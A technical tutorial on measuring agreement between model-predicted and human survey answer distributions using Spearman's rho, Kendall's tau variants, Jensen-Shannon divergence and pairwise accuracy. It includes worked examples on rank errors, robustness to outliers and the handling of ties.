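# Comparing predicted and reference distributions with Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau and Jensen-Shannon divergence

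## The two distributions and the three measures

A probability distribution over answer options gives each option a share, and the shares add up to one. People who evaluate language models often compare two such distributions for the same question. The predicted distribution comes from a model, and the reference distribution comes from the source they judge the model against, usually a sample of people who answered the question. Three common measures of their agreement are Spearman's rho (ρ), Kendall's tau (τ) and Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). Rho, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, and tau, which Maurice Kendall published in 1938, compare only the order in which the two distributions rank the options. JSD, named after Johan Jensen and Claude Shannon, compares the shares themselves. One prediction can therefore score better than another on rho and tau but worse on JSD.

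In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed people summaries of books and asked how likely they were to read each one, on a four-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". They also instructed five language models to answer as a group of Democrats would. On average over 235 books and the five models, 13% of the simulated answers were "very unlikely" and 25% were "very likely", compared with 33% and 12% among the Democrats in the sample. The simulated shares are off by 20 and 13 percentage points, and the two extreme answers are in the wrong order.

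In what follows, an item is one question, text or scenario that has both a predicted and a reference distribution, and an option is one of its possible answers. A made-up item with three options keeps the arithmetic short. Suppose a city asks residents whether it should build a tram line, and 60% answer yes, 30% no and 10% not sure. Two models predict the result:

| Option | Reference (rank) | Prediction A (rank) | Prediction B (rank) |
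|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 (1) | 0.90 (1) | 0.44 (2) |
| No | 0.30 (2) | 0.08 (2) | 0.46 (1) |
| Not sure | 0.10 (3) | 0.02 (3) | 0.10 (3) |

Prediction A has the options in the right order but gives "yes" far too large a share. Prediction B has the wrong option in first place, by two points, and none of its shares is off by more than 16 points.

### Getting a distribution out of a model

The evaluator has to extract a predicted share for each survey answer from the language model. There are several ways to do this, and they can give very different distributions for the same model and question.

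One way to get the predicted distribution is to read token probabilities. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The evaluator labels the options A, B and C, ends the prompt where the letter should come, and reads the probabilities of those letters. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, requested the 20 most probable first tokens, kept the ones that matched an option letter and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. This takes less compute than generating answers repeatedly, and they had 2,420 demographic groups in 59 countries to cover. The method works less well when an answer takes several tokens, and *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) gives the example of three-letter airport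 codes.

The evaluator can also ask the model for the percentages directly. In *SIMBENCH*, a benchmark that puts 20 datasets of human answers into one format, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) told models to estimate what percentage of a described group would choose each option, in whole numbers that sum to 100. Papers often call the result a verbalized distribution.

In repeated sampling, the evaluator asks the model the same question many times as if it were a respondent, has it pick one option each time and counts the picks. *Beyond Averages* (2026) uses this method on survey answers that include how much people would buy. Some evaluators describe a different person in each prompt. As a shortcut, Meister and colleagues had the model write a string of 30 letters in one go, each standing for one simulated answer. Thirty draws give a coarse estimate, since even 30 draws from the true human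 distribution differed from it by 0.115 on average in total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions.

If the answer is a single token and the sampling settings leave the model's probabilities unchanged, the answer frequencies from repeatedly sampling one fixed prompt converge on the token probabilities. The percentages the model states are text about a group of people, and they need not match the probabilities with which the model would pick each answer itself.

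Hu and colleagues compared token probabilities and stated percentages for instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Stated percentages scored higher for every instruction-tuned model they tested. With token probabilities, many of these models scored far below zero, which is the score for an even split over the options. Base models, which lack that further training, did reasonably well with token probabilities. The benchmark therefore uses token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for the rest.

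Meister and colleagues had found the same gap earlier. GPT-4's stated percentages had an average TVD of 0.229 from the human answers, compared with 0.278 for its 30-letter strings and 0.550 for its token probabilities. An even split would have scored 0.363. Lack of knowledge about the people in question cannot fully explain the gap, because it also appeared when the researchers told a model the bias of a coin and asked it to simulate a flip. The stated percentages and the strings of flips came close to the given bias, but the token probabilities were badly off.

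The effect of this choice varies by survey. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tried eight methods on ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and four political surveys. They simulated individual respondents and averaged the results within subgroups. Stated distributions cut the TVD by about 0.22 and 0.30 compared with first-token probabilities on two German election surveys. On a survey of the 2016 US election, the reduction was 0.03 and not statistically significant.

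Token probabilities are less accurate partly because they are overconfident, which an evaluator can correct. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses accuracy as a number of respondents. A model is worth r respondents if its mean squared error equals that of a random sample of r people. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, raw token probabilities were worth 3.9 respondents, less than an even split at 4.4, and stated percentages were worth 5.7. The researchers then rescaled the token probabilities with two constants fitted on other surveys, one to flatten the distribution and one to adjust options such as "don't know". This raised their worth to 7.0 respondents, slightly above the 6.5 for rescaled stated percentages. So for small models, comparing the two methods without rescaling makes token probabilities look weaker than they are. For the large GPT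 and Claude models, the researchers relied on stated percentages. Averaging over a panel of sixteen simulated people brought no consistent gain. With Claude Fable 5.2 the panel was worth 22.0 respondents, against 23.2 without it, and with GPT-6.1 Sol it was worth 16.0, against 20.3.

The labels and the order of the options also affect the result. Bang and colleagues averaged token probabilities over the original and the reversed order to reduce the effect of position. But *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) points out that if the human survey fixed the order of the options, averaging a model's answers over arbitrary orders changes the simulation's target. Whichever measure the evaluator applies, the score depends on the prompt and the extraction method as well as the model.

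### Comparing the order

Both rank measures first replace the probabilities with their ranks. The largest probability gets rank 1, the next largest rank 2, and so on, as in the table above.

Spearman's ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks. It runs from −1, for a fully reversed order, to 1, for an identical one. If no two options have equal shares, it has a short formula. Let n be the number of options and d the difference between an option's two ranks. Then

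ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The formula follows from the fact that, without ties, both lists contain the numbers 1 to n. The squared deviations of those numbers from their mean always add up to n(n² − 1)/12. Writing each d as the difference of two such deviations and expanding the square gives Σd² = 2 × n(n² − 1)/12 × (1 − ρ), and solving for ρ yields the line above. (Equal shares break this shortcut, and τ needs a correction for them too.)

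For prediction A every d is zero, so ρ = 1. Prediction B swaps "yes" and "no", which gives differences of 1, −1 and 0. Their squares add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

Kendall's τ works on pairs of options instead. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A pair is concordant if both distributions put its two options in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite order. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

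τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The tram example has three pairs of options. Prediction A has all three in the right order, so τ = 1. Prediction B reverses "yes" and "no" but still ranks both above "not sure", so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. τ is the chance that the two distributions agree on the order of a randomly drawn pair minus the chance that they disagree, which for prediction B is 2/3 − 1/3.

The same swap lowers ρ by 1/2 and τ by 2/3. The two measures are scaled differently, so a ρ from one paper and a τ from another are not directly comparable.

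With three options and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and τ can only be 1, 1/3, −1/3 or −1. Small changes in the shares can therefore change the score a lot. If prediction B had 0.46 on "yes" and 0.44 on "no", both coefficients would rise to 1. Large changes can also leave the score the same. For example, both coefficients would stay at 1 if prediction A went to 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005.

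### Comparing the probabilities

JSD builds on entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For a distribution P with shares p, the entropy is

H(P) = −Σ p log₂ p

where an option with a share of zero adds nothing. With the logarithm in base 2 the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when one option has everything and highest when all options are equal, which for three options means log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. The reference distribution has an entropy of 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 = 1.295 bits. Prediction A, with nearly everything on one option, has 0.541 bits, and prediction B has 1.369.

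Entropy describes one distribution at a time. It cannot compare two on its own, since shuffling the shares among the options leaves it unchanged. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence does compare two, option by option:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to record answers that follow P with a code designed for Q. With the reference as P and prediction A as Q, it is 0.453 bits. Swapping them gives 0.327 bits, so the order matters. KL divergence is also infinite if the prediction gives 0% to any option that people chose. A model that rounds "not sure" down to 0% on one question where some people chose it would have an infinite average over the whole survey.

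JSD avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them. The midpoint, or mixture, is M = (P + Q)/2, and it is zero only where both distributions are zero. JSD is the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M). The logarithms rearrange into a form that is easier to compute, the entropy of the mixture minus the mean of the two entropies:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

For prediction A, the mixture with the reference is (0.75, 0.19, 0.06), which has an entropy of 1.010 bits. The mean of the reference and prediction entropies is (1.295 + 0.541)/2 = 0.918 bits. The JSD is the mixture's entropy minus this mean, about 0.092 bits. For prediction B, the mixture is (0.52, 0.38, 0.10), with an entropy of 1.353 bits. The mean of the reference and prediction entropies is 1.332 bits, so the JSD is about 0.021 bits.

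Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether an answer is drawn from the reference or the prediction. JSD is the average amount of information, in bits, that the answer gives about which distribution it came from. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no option in common, because the answer then always identifies its source.

JSD applies to any two distributions over the same options, including two from the same model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* uses it to compare the elicitation methods described above, with travel destinations as the options. Stated distributions covered 34 or 35 destinations, with an entropy of about 4 bits. Repeated requests for a single choice gave a degenerate distribution. The JSD between the stated and degenerate distributions was 0.61 or 0.64, depending on the sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random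 the draws are). Those values are large whatever the base of the logarithm, and many times larger than the JSD between either tram prediction and its reference.

For the tram line, the results side by side are:

| Measure | Prediction A | Prediction B | Closer to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| τ | 1 | 1/3 | A |
| JSD (bits) | 0.092 | 0.021 | B |

All the measures are correct here, and which prediction is better depends on its use. Prediction A is better for a campaign that only wants to know which answer will win, but it would badly mislead a planner who wants to know how much opposition to expect, because it puts the "no" share at 8% when the reference share is 30%.

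### Ranking options or ranking items

So far, the two rank coefficients have compared orderings of a single item's options. Papers also use them in another way, and do not always make clear which use applies.

In the within-item use, the evaluator ranks each item's options by their shares and computes one ρ or τ per item. A survey of 200 items yields 200 coefficients, each based on perhaps three to five options. In the across-item use, the evaluator reduces each item to one number, such as the share of "yes", and ranks the items by that number. The whole survey then yields a single coefficient, with n = 200. A high value means that questions with a higher share of "yes" answers also tend to have higher predictions.

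Three yes/no items are enough to show how far apart the two can be. The table gives the share of "yes" among people and in the predictions of two invented models:

| Item | People | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Model X puts "yes" ahead of "no" on all three items, as people do, so its within-item ρ is 1 on each. It ranks the items in reverse order, however, so its across-item ρ is −1. Model Y has the wrong majority on every item, so its within-item ρ is −1 on each. Its across-item ρ is still 1, because its "yes" share is 40 points too low on every item and shifting every item equally does not affect an across-item rank correlation. Kendall's τ gives the same values in all of these cases. Within a two-option item, a rank correlation depends only on which option has the majority.

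The across-item use also needs a number that means the same thing for every item. The share of "yes" answers works if all the items are yes/no questions, and the mean rating works if they share a scale. A mixed survey, with one item on favourite party and the next on commuting, has no obvious number to use, so the within-item use is the natural choice.

Evaluators sometimes rank the models as well. Bang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the accuracy of sixteen simulators on older surveys and their accuracy on new polls. This is good evidence that the same models are more accurate on both sets of questions, but it doesn't show whether any of them puts the answers to a question in the right order.

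"Spearman correlation with human answers" could refer to either of the first two uses. Hu and colleagues list a Spearman rank correlation for eight models next to TVD and JSD, but do not specify whether they ranked options within each item or values across items. A paper can remove this ambiguity by stating what was ranked and the number of ranked values, n. If n is 4, the coefficient almost certainly compares the options of one item, and if n is 500, it compares values across the whole dataset.

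## How one badly misplaced option or item moves Spearman and Kendall

Statisticians often call rank correlations robust, meaning that outliers have little effect on them. An outlier here can be an extreme value, such as a predicted share of 97% for an option that 40% of people chose, or a large error in rank, such as a prediction that puts the most popular option last. An extreme value doesn't change ρ or τ if its rank stays the same. A large error in rank lowers both, and a large enough one lowers ρ more than τ.

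Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options, and a model predicts 97%, 2%, 0.7% and 0.3%. The order is right, so ρ and τ are both 1, although the first share is 57 points too high. The Pearson correlation between the shares is 0.78. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data*, note that a single far outlier can take a Pearson correlation from 0.9 to −0.9. A second model predicts 10%, 40%, 30% and 20%. Its largest error is 30 points, but it ranks the most popular option last, so ρ drops to −0.2 and τ to 0.

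### Why the distance matters more for Spearman

Both coefficients can be written in terms of discordant pairs. For τ this is immediate. With D discordant pairs out of n(n − 1)/2,

τ = 1 − 4D / (n(n − 1))

For ρ, let an option have rank i in the reference and rank p in the prediction, so that d = i − p. An option moves down one place for each option that overtakes it and up one place for each option it overtakes, so p − i is the number of options that overtook it minus the number it overtook. Each discordant pair contains one overtaken option, with reference rank i, and one overtaking option, with a larger reference rank j. In the sum Σi(p − i) over all options, the pair contributes i for the overtaken option and −j for the overtaking one, a total of −(j − i). The sum is therefore −G, where G is the total of the rank gaps j − i over all discordant pairs.

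Both lists contain the numbers 1 to n, so Σp² = Σi². Expanding the square then gives Σd² = 2Σi² − 2Σip = −2Σi(p − i), and hence

Σd² = 2G

Putting this into the formula for ρ gives

ρ = 1 − 12G / (n(n² − 1))

The rank gaps of all pairs add up to n(n² − 1)/6. So ρ is 1 minus twice the discordant pairs' share of this total, while τ is 1 minus twice their share of the number of pairs. A discordant pair from opposite ends of the list therefore counts n − 1 times as much in ρ as a discordant pair of neighbours, but the two count equally in τ.

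Schreyer, Paulin and Trutschnig (2015), in *On the exact region determined by Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho*, prove the same relation for continuous variables. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025) gives an equivalent form of ρ that multiplies each pair's gap in one ranking by its signed gap in the other and sums the products. Keeping only the sign of each product gives the sum used to calculate τ.

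### Errors in a list of ten

Suppose the city from the tram example asks residents which of ten problems it should tackle first. Housing comes first in the reference and street lighting last. Ten options make 45 pairs, with a total gap of 165. Here are four ways in which a prediction could get the order wrong:

| Error in the predicted order | Discordant pairs | Sum of their gaps | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
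| Two neighbours swapped | 1 | 1 | 0.988 | 0.956 |
| Three blocks of three neighbours reversed | 9 | 12 | 0.855 | 0.600 |
| Housing moved from first to last | 9 | 45 | 0.455 | 0.600 |
| Housing and street lighting swapped | 17 | 81 | 0.018 | 0.244 |

Reversing three blocks of three changes the order from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 to 3, 2, 1, 6, 5, 4, 9, 8, 7, 10. No problem moves more than two places. Moving housing from first to last leaves the other nine problems in the correct order relative to each other. Both errors create nine discordant pairs, so τ is 0.60 for each. But ρ is 0.40 lower when housing is moved, because ρ also depends on how far apart the two problems in each discordant pair should be ranked. These gaps range from 1 to 9 places for the pairs with housing, but are only 1 or 2 places for the pairs in the blocks.

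The squared differences give the same answer. Housing is nine places off and contributes 81 to Σd², while the other nine problems each move up one place and contribute 1, so housing accounts for nine tenths of the total. *The exact Spearman rho-footrule region via optimal transport* (2026) compares this squared rank error with the absolute error Σ|d|. With absolute error, housing would contribute 9 out of 18, or half.

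In general, an option that moves k places past others creates k discordant pairs, with gaps of 1 to k. This lowers ρ by 6k(k + 1)/(n(n² − 1)) and τ by 4k/(n(n − 1)). For a move from one end of the list to the other, k is n − 1, and the losses simplify to

6/(n + 1) in ρ and 4/n in τ

With ten options, moving one from first to last in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers Spearman's rho by 0.545 and Kendall's tau by 0.40. The drops are 0.059 and 0.04 with 100 items, and 0.012 and 0.008 with 500. So one badly misplaced item lowers either coefficient substantially in a short list but barely changes it in a long one.

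The formulas also show that moving a single option k places in a list of n lowers ρ more than τ only if k + 1 is more than two thirds of n + 1. In a list of ten, that means a move of at least seven places. Any shorter move in that list, such as a swap of two neighbours, lowers τ more.

### Different scales

Comparing these losses directly can mislead, because ρ and τ take different values for the same strength of relationship. The usual reference case is a bivariate normal distribution with Pearson correlation r. In large samples from it, ρ is (6/π) arcsin(r/2) and τ is (2/π) arcsin(r). This gives ρ = 0.79 and τ = 0.59 when r = 0.8, and ρ = 0.48 and τ = 0.33 when r = 0.5.

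No formula converts one coefficient into the other for all data, as the two cases with τ = 0.60 show. But there are limits to how far apart they can be:

−1 ≤ 3τ − 2ρ ≤ 1

Schreyer and colleagues trace this inequality to a 1950 paper by Henry Daniels. The upper limit follows from the rank gaps. Any option ranked between the two members of a discordant pair in the reference must be discordant with at least one of them, so the three options contain at least two discordant pairs. There are G − D such triples, because a discordant pair with gap g has g − 1 options in between. Each discordant pair belongs to n − 2 triples of any kind, so D(n − 2) is at least 2(G − D), and therefore G is at most nD/2, so the average gap of the discordant pairs is at most half the length of the list.

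It follows that 1 − ρ is at most 1.5n/(n + 1) times (1 − τ), so it is less than 1.5 times as large. This gives the upper limit, and reversing one of the two rankings gives the lower limit. Moving the first option to the end makes the ratio of (1 − ρ) to (1 − τ) exactly 1.5n/(n + 1). The table's 0.455 is therefore the lowest ρ possible for ten options with τ = 0.60.

For continuous variables, a second classical inequality limits ρ from the other side. Together, the two inequalities allow any ρ from 0.40 to 0.92 when τ is 0.60. Schreyer and colleagues determined the exact region of possible pairs of τ and ρ, which had been an open question for about sixty years.

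### The influence of a single item

*Influence functions of the Spearman and Kendall correlation measures* (Croux and Dehon, 2010) is the standard study of how outliers affect the two coefficients. It applies most directly when the coefficients are computed across items, with each item as one data point.

An influence function describes what happens to a coefficient when a tiny fraction ε of the data moves to one chosen point. It is the change in the coefficient divided by ε, as ε goes to zero. For Pearson's correlation at a bivariate normal distribution with standardised variables, the influence of a point (x, y) is xy − r(x² + y²)/2. This grows without limit as the point moves away, so a single item can do unlimited damage. For τ the influence is

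2(2P − 1 − τ)

where P is the probability that the new point is concordant with a randomly drawn existing one. A probability stays between 0 and 1, so this influence is bounded. The function for ρ is longer, but it depends on x and y only through their positions in the two distributions, and it is bounded too.

The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute influence a single point can have. When the correlation is positive, the most damaging point is extremely high on one variable and extremely low on the other, as in the first-to-last error. At a perfect correlation, the influence of such a point is −6 for ρ and −4 for τ. Divided by n, these values match the losses of 6/(n + 1) and 4/n when n is large.

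To compare the coefficients fairly, Croux and Dehon converted both into estimates of r by inverting the arcsine formulas. The two influence functions are identical at r = 0. At r = 0.8, the sensitivity is about 5.1 for Spearman and 3.0 for Kendall. As r approaches 1, Kendall's sensitivity falls to zero while Spearman's stays above 5. Part of that contrast comes from the conversion, because the curve that turns τ into an estimate of r is flat near 1. An evaluator who reports τ itself would still see the loss of 4/n.

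An extra item that agrees with the rest can also move the coefficients. Zhang (2024), in *Asymptotic expected sensitivity function and its applications to nonparametric correlation estimators*, compared the effect of adding one observation at a correlation of 0.7. Kendall's coefficient was more robust than Spearman's to most discordant points but less robust to concordant ones. The difference for concordant points is small. By Croux and Dehon's formulas, after conversion, the most favourable point has an influence of 1.14 on Kendall's coefficient and 0.93 on Spearman's, and the most damaging point has an influence of −3.35 on Kendall's and −4.95 on Spearman's.

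Robust measures are usually less precise on clean data, but the loss is modest for Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients. Croux and Dehon put the efficiency of both, relative to Pearson's correlation, above 70% at every value of r. At 70% efficiency, a coefficient needs 100 items to be as precise as Pearson's is with 70. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2013) derived the exact limits in *A comparative analysis of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*. Both coefficients have an efficiency of 91% when r is 0. As r approaches 1, Kendall's falls to 83% and Spearman's to 69.5%, just below Croux and Dehon's rounded figure of 70%.

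### Several bad items at once

Influence functions only cover very small amounts of contamination. To test larger ones, Croux and Dehon drew 10,000 samples from a normal distribution with r = 0.8 and replaced some of the points with outliers at (5, −5), five standard deviations above the mean on one variable and five below it on the other. They measured the mean squared error of the estimated r and multiplied it by the sample size. For samples of 100 the results were:

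| Outliers | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 13.89 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 102.04 | 6.67 | 2.99 |
| 10% | 167.48 | 24.03 | 12.46 |

With 5% outliers, the typical (root mean square) error in r is about 0.26 for Spearman and 0.17 for Kendall. These errors are considerable, but far smaller than Pearson's error of about 1.0, which would typically push an estimate of a true correlation of 0.8 below zero.

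The Pearson column overstates the effect for survey shares, which cannot lie five standard deviations from the mean in both directions. The Spearman and Kendall columns apply better to survey shares because they depend only on ranks. An item with the highest "yes" share among people and the lowest predicted share lowers ρ and τ by the same amount whether the prediction is 2% or 20%.

Spearman and Kendall differ less when the errors are less extreme. In a second simulation, the outliers came from a normal distribution with the opposite correlation, so their individual values looked ordinary. When these outliers made up 5% of samples of 100, the figures were 0.42 for Spearman, 0.32 for Kendall and 0.40 for Pearson.

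Xu and colleagues studied another kind of contamination, in which a fraction ε of the points has a very large variance. If those points are uncorrelated, the expected value of τ is multiplied by about 1 − 2ε and that of ρ by about 1 − 3ε. The factors differ because Kendall's τ compares two random points, while Spearman's ρ involves three. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) defines ρ through the product of two signs, one comparing the first point with a second on one variable, the other comparing the first point with a third on the other variable. The chance of including a contaminated point is about 2ε with two points and 3ε with three.

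With r = 0.8 and 5% contamination, τ would fall from 0.59 to 0.53 and ρ from 0.79 to 0.67. The lower values convert to estimates of r of 0.74 from τ and 0.69 from ρ. A 2002 book by Shevlyakov and Vilchevski gave a factor of 1 − ε for ρ, which would make ρ more robust than τ, but simulations by Xu and colleagues matched 1 − 3ε.

The same 2 and 3 appear in the worst case. Suppose a model orders most items perfectly but reverses a fraction ε of them, half from the top of the list and half from the bottom. Every pair with a reversed item is then discordant. For long lists the coefficients are

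τ = 2(1 − ε)² − 1 and ρ = 2(1 − ε)³ − 1

On a survey of 200 items, ten such reversals would leave τ at 0.80 and ρ at 0.71. This could happen if the model missed the word "not" in ten questions with very lopsided answers. The breakdown value is the fraction of reversed items that brings a perfect correlation down to zero. The formulas give 29.3% for Kendall and 20.6% for Spearman, and Raymaekers and Rousseeuw report the same value for Spearman.

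Croux and Dehon conclude that Kendall's coefficient is more robust and more efficient than Spearman's. Xu and colleagues mostly agree, but found that Spearman's has the smaller mean squared error when the sample is small and the correlation is weak. In their contaminated data, Spearman's still had a slight advantage near r = 0.

### Three or four options

Survey questions often have only three or four options, so rankings of the options within an item are rarely long. For such short rankings, the choice between ρ and τ matters much less, and it matters more that both can take only a few values.

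With three options, each of the four possible values of ρ corresponds to exactly one value of τ. The two can never disagree about which of two predictions for an item is better. With four options there are 24 possible orders. These produce seven values of τ, in steps of 1/3, and eleven of ρ, in steps of 0.2. The only difference is that ρ separates some orders that τ puts level. For example, three quite different orders have a τ of 0:

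| Predicted rank of the options that people rank 1, 2, 3, 4 | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | −0.2 | 0 |

Five is the smallest number of options for which Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients can rank two predictions in opposite orders. Moving the first option to the end gives τ = 0.2 and ρ = 0. Predicted ranks of 4, 3, 1, 2, 5 for the options in reference order give τ = 0 and ρ = 0.1. Kendall's coefficient is therefore higher for the first prediction, while Spearman's is higher for the second.

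With so few possible orders, a high score on one item is weak evidence. A model that ordered three options at random would get ρ = 1 on one item in six and at least 0.5 on half of them. With four options it would reach 0.8 or more on one item in six. A single misplacement also uses up most of the scale. Moving the first of four options to the end lowers ρ by 1.2 and τ by 1.0. (Options with equal shares add a further complication, which needs its own treatment.)

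### When sensitivity is an advantage

The robustness literature treats an outlier as contamination, such as a faulty instrument reading, that carries no information about the relationship of interest, so a good estimator should ignore it as far as possible. In model evaluation, the misplaced option is often the model's own mistake, which the evaluator may want to detect. If a city used the prediction to decide what to tackle first, putting housing last would be a much worse failure than shuffling neighbouring options. Kendall's coefficient is 0.60 in both cases but Spearman's differs, so Spearman's sensitivity is an advantage for this purpose.

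The argument for a sensitive coefficient is weaker if the error is in the reference data, for example because someone coded a scale backwards or mislabeled an option. A sensitive coefficient then lowers the model's score more than a robust one would, even though the model didn't make the mistake.

Spearman's ρ is also an imperfect way to detect gross mistakes, because a large error in rank can be a small error in shares. Suppose the shares of the ten problems run from 10.9% down to 9.1% in steps of 0.2 points, with housing first. A model that predicts 9.0% for housing and spreads the missing 1.9 points evenly over the rest moves housing from first to last. This gives a ρ of 0.455, the same as if half the city had chosen housing and the model had made the same ranking error. Moving the least popular problem to the top lowers ρ as much as moving the most popular one to the bottom, though the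 two mistakes could have very different consequences. Evaluators who care more about the top of the list can use weighted versions of Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients.

When ρ and τ are computed across a long list of items, one badly misplaced item barely lowers either. If a model puts 499 items in perfect order but ranks the item with the highest "yes" share last, ρ is still 0.988 and τ is 0.992. An evaluator can find such items by sorting the list by the size of the rank difference d and reading those at the top.

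## Ties in the ranks

The formulas for ρ and τ above assume that no two options have equal shares. When two shares are equal, neither option ranks above the other, and the evaluator has to decide how to score the pair. Statisticians have proposed several rules for this, and the choice of rule can change a model's position on a leaderboard.

### Where ties come from

When a model states percentages as whole numbers, options with similar estimates often get the same number and tie. Token probabilities have many decimal places, so they almost never tie.

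Zeros also cause ties. Options that nobody chose tie for last place in the reference, and options that a model puts at 0% tie for last place in the prediction. If the prediction comes from repeated sampling and the model picks the same option every time, all the other options tie at zero.

Small groups of raters also produce ties, because five raters can only give shares in steps of 20%. Suppose a researcher draws five residents at random from the city in the tram example, where 60% say yes, 30% no and 10% not sure. At least two of the three options tie in 39% of such samples, even though no two shares in the city are equal.

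When an evaluator ranks items instead of options, ties come mostly from short rating scales. If 200 items each have a rating from 1 to 5, at least 3,900 of the 19,900 pairs of items tie, or about 20%. The number of ties is lowest when each rating has 40 items, and any uneven split raises it.

### Average ranks for Spearman

For Spearman's ρ, tied options each get the average of the ranks they occupy. A prediction of 50% yes, 25% no and 25% not sure therefore has ranks 1, 2.5 and 2.5. ρ is still the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks. It is 0.866 between this prediction and the tram reference, which has ranks 1, 2 and 3.

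The short formula with Σd² gives 0.875 here, which is slightly wrong. It relies on the squared deviations of each list of ranks adding up to n(n² − 1)/12, and every group of t tied options lowers that sum by t(t² − 1)/12. The error is small with few ties but can be serious with many. If all the options tie in the reference, ρ is undefined because its denominator is zero, but the short formula still returns exactly 0.5 for every prediction without ties, whatever the number of options. An evaluator who programs the short formula by hand could therefore report moderate agreement on items for which ρ is undefined.

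### Four versions of Kendall's coefficient

A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, so it adds nothing to C − D. The versions of Kendall's coefficient differ in what they divide by. Let N be the number of all pairs, n(n − 1)/2. Let Tᵣ be the number of pairs tied in the reference and Tₚ the number tied in the prediction, with pairs tied in both included in each. Let k be the number of distinct values in whichever list has fewer. Then

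τ-a = (C − D) / N

τ-b = (C − D) / √((N − Tᵣ)(N − Tₚ))

τ-c = 2(C − D) / (n²(k − 1)/k)

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

τ-a is Kendall's original coefficient. Tied pairs stay in the denominator, so τ-a cannot reach 1 if there are any ties, even when the two lists are identical.

Kendall published τ-b in 1945 to correct this. Under τ-b, two identical lists score 1 unless all their values are equal. A pair tied in only one list still lowers the score, because it remains in one of the two factors under the square root. A pair tied in both lists drops out of both factors and has no effect. SciPy, a widely used Python library, computes τ-b by default, so an unlabelled τ in a recent paper is often τ-b.

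Alan Stuart proposed τ-c in 1953 for lists with different numbers of distinct values, such as a yes/no label and a decimal score. τ-b cannot reach 1 for such lists. If 100 of 200 items have the label "yes" and a model scores all of them higher than the rest, with no two scores equal, τ-b is 0.71 and τ-c is 1. The denominator of τ-c is the largest number of untied pairs possible with k distinct values, so τ-c stays below 1 if the items are unevenly divided among those values.

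Goodman and Kruskal's gamma (1954) leaves out every tied pair. It is the easiest of the four to inflate, because predicting ties between options whose order is uncertain avoids discordant pairs.

These differences become large when a model puts 100% on the option with the largest reference share. Suppose there are ten options, all with different reference shares. The top option forms nine concordant pairs with the others, and the remaining 36 pairs tie in the prediction. τ-a is then 0.20, τ-b is 0.45, τ-c is 0.36 and gamma is 1. Spearman's ρ is 0.52.

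### A scorer that gets the ties right

Machine translation researchers have studied ties more closely than most, because they rank translations by quality and many translations are equally good. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition for automatic scorers, which are programs that rate translations, and compares each scorer's ratings with people's ratings. Each source text corresponds to an item, and its translations by different systems correspond to the options.

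Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, give an example with six translations. The list h holds the human scores, and m₁ and m₂ come from two scorers:

h = [0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2]

m₁ = [0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1]

m₂ = [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5]

The first scorer, m₁, ties the same four translations as the human raters and swaps the last two. Of the 15 pairs, 8 are concordant, 1 is discordant and 6 are tied in both lists. The second scorer, m₂, puts all nine untied pairs in the right order but also ranks the six pairs that the raters tied. If matching a tie counts as correct, m₁ gets one pair wrong and m₂ gets six wrong.

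| Measure | m₁ | m₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| τ-a | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| τ-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| τ-c | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gamma | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise accuracy with ties | 0.93 | 0.60 |

(Deutsch and colleagues print half these values for τ-c, because their formula lacks the factor of 2.)

τ-b treats the two scorers as practically equal. τ-a, τ-c and gamma all prefer m₂, and they give it the same score as they would give an exact copy of h. Spearman's ρ prefers m₁, but only by 0.07.

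The last row is the measure that Deutsch and colleagues propose. Pairwise accuracy with ties is the share of all pairs that the scorer either puts in the right order or correctly ties:

accuracy = (C + pairs tied in both) / N

Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1 and is defined even when all the values in a list are equal. In that case τ-a is 0 and the other correlations in the table are undefined. Items with an undefined score usually drop out of averages.

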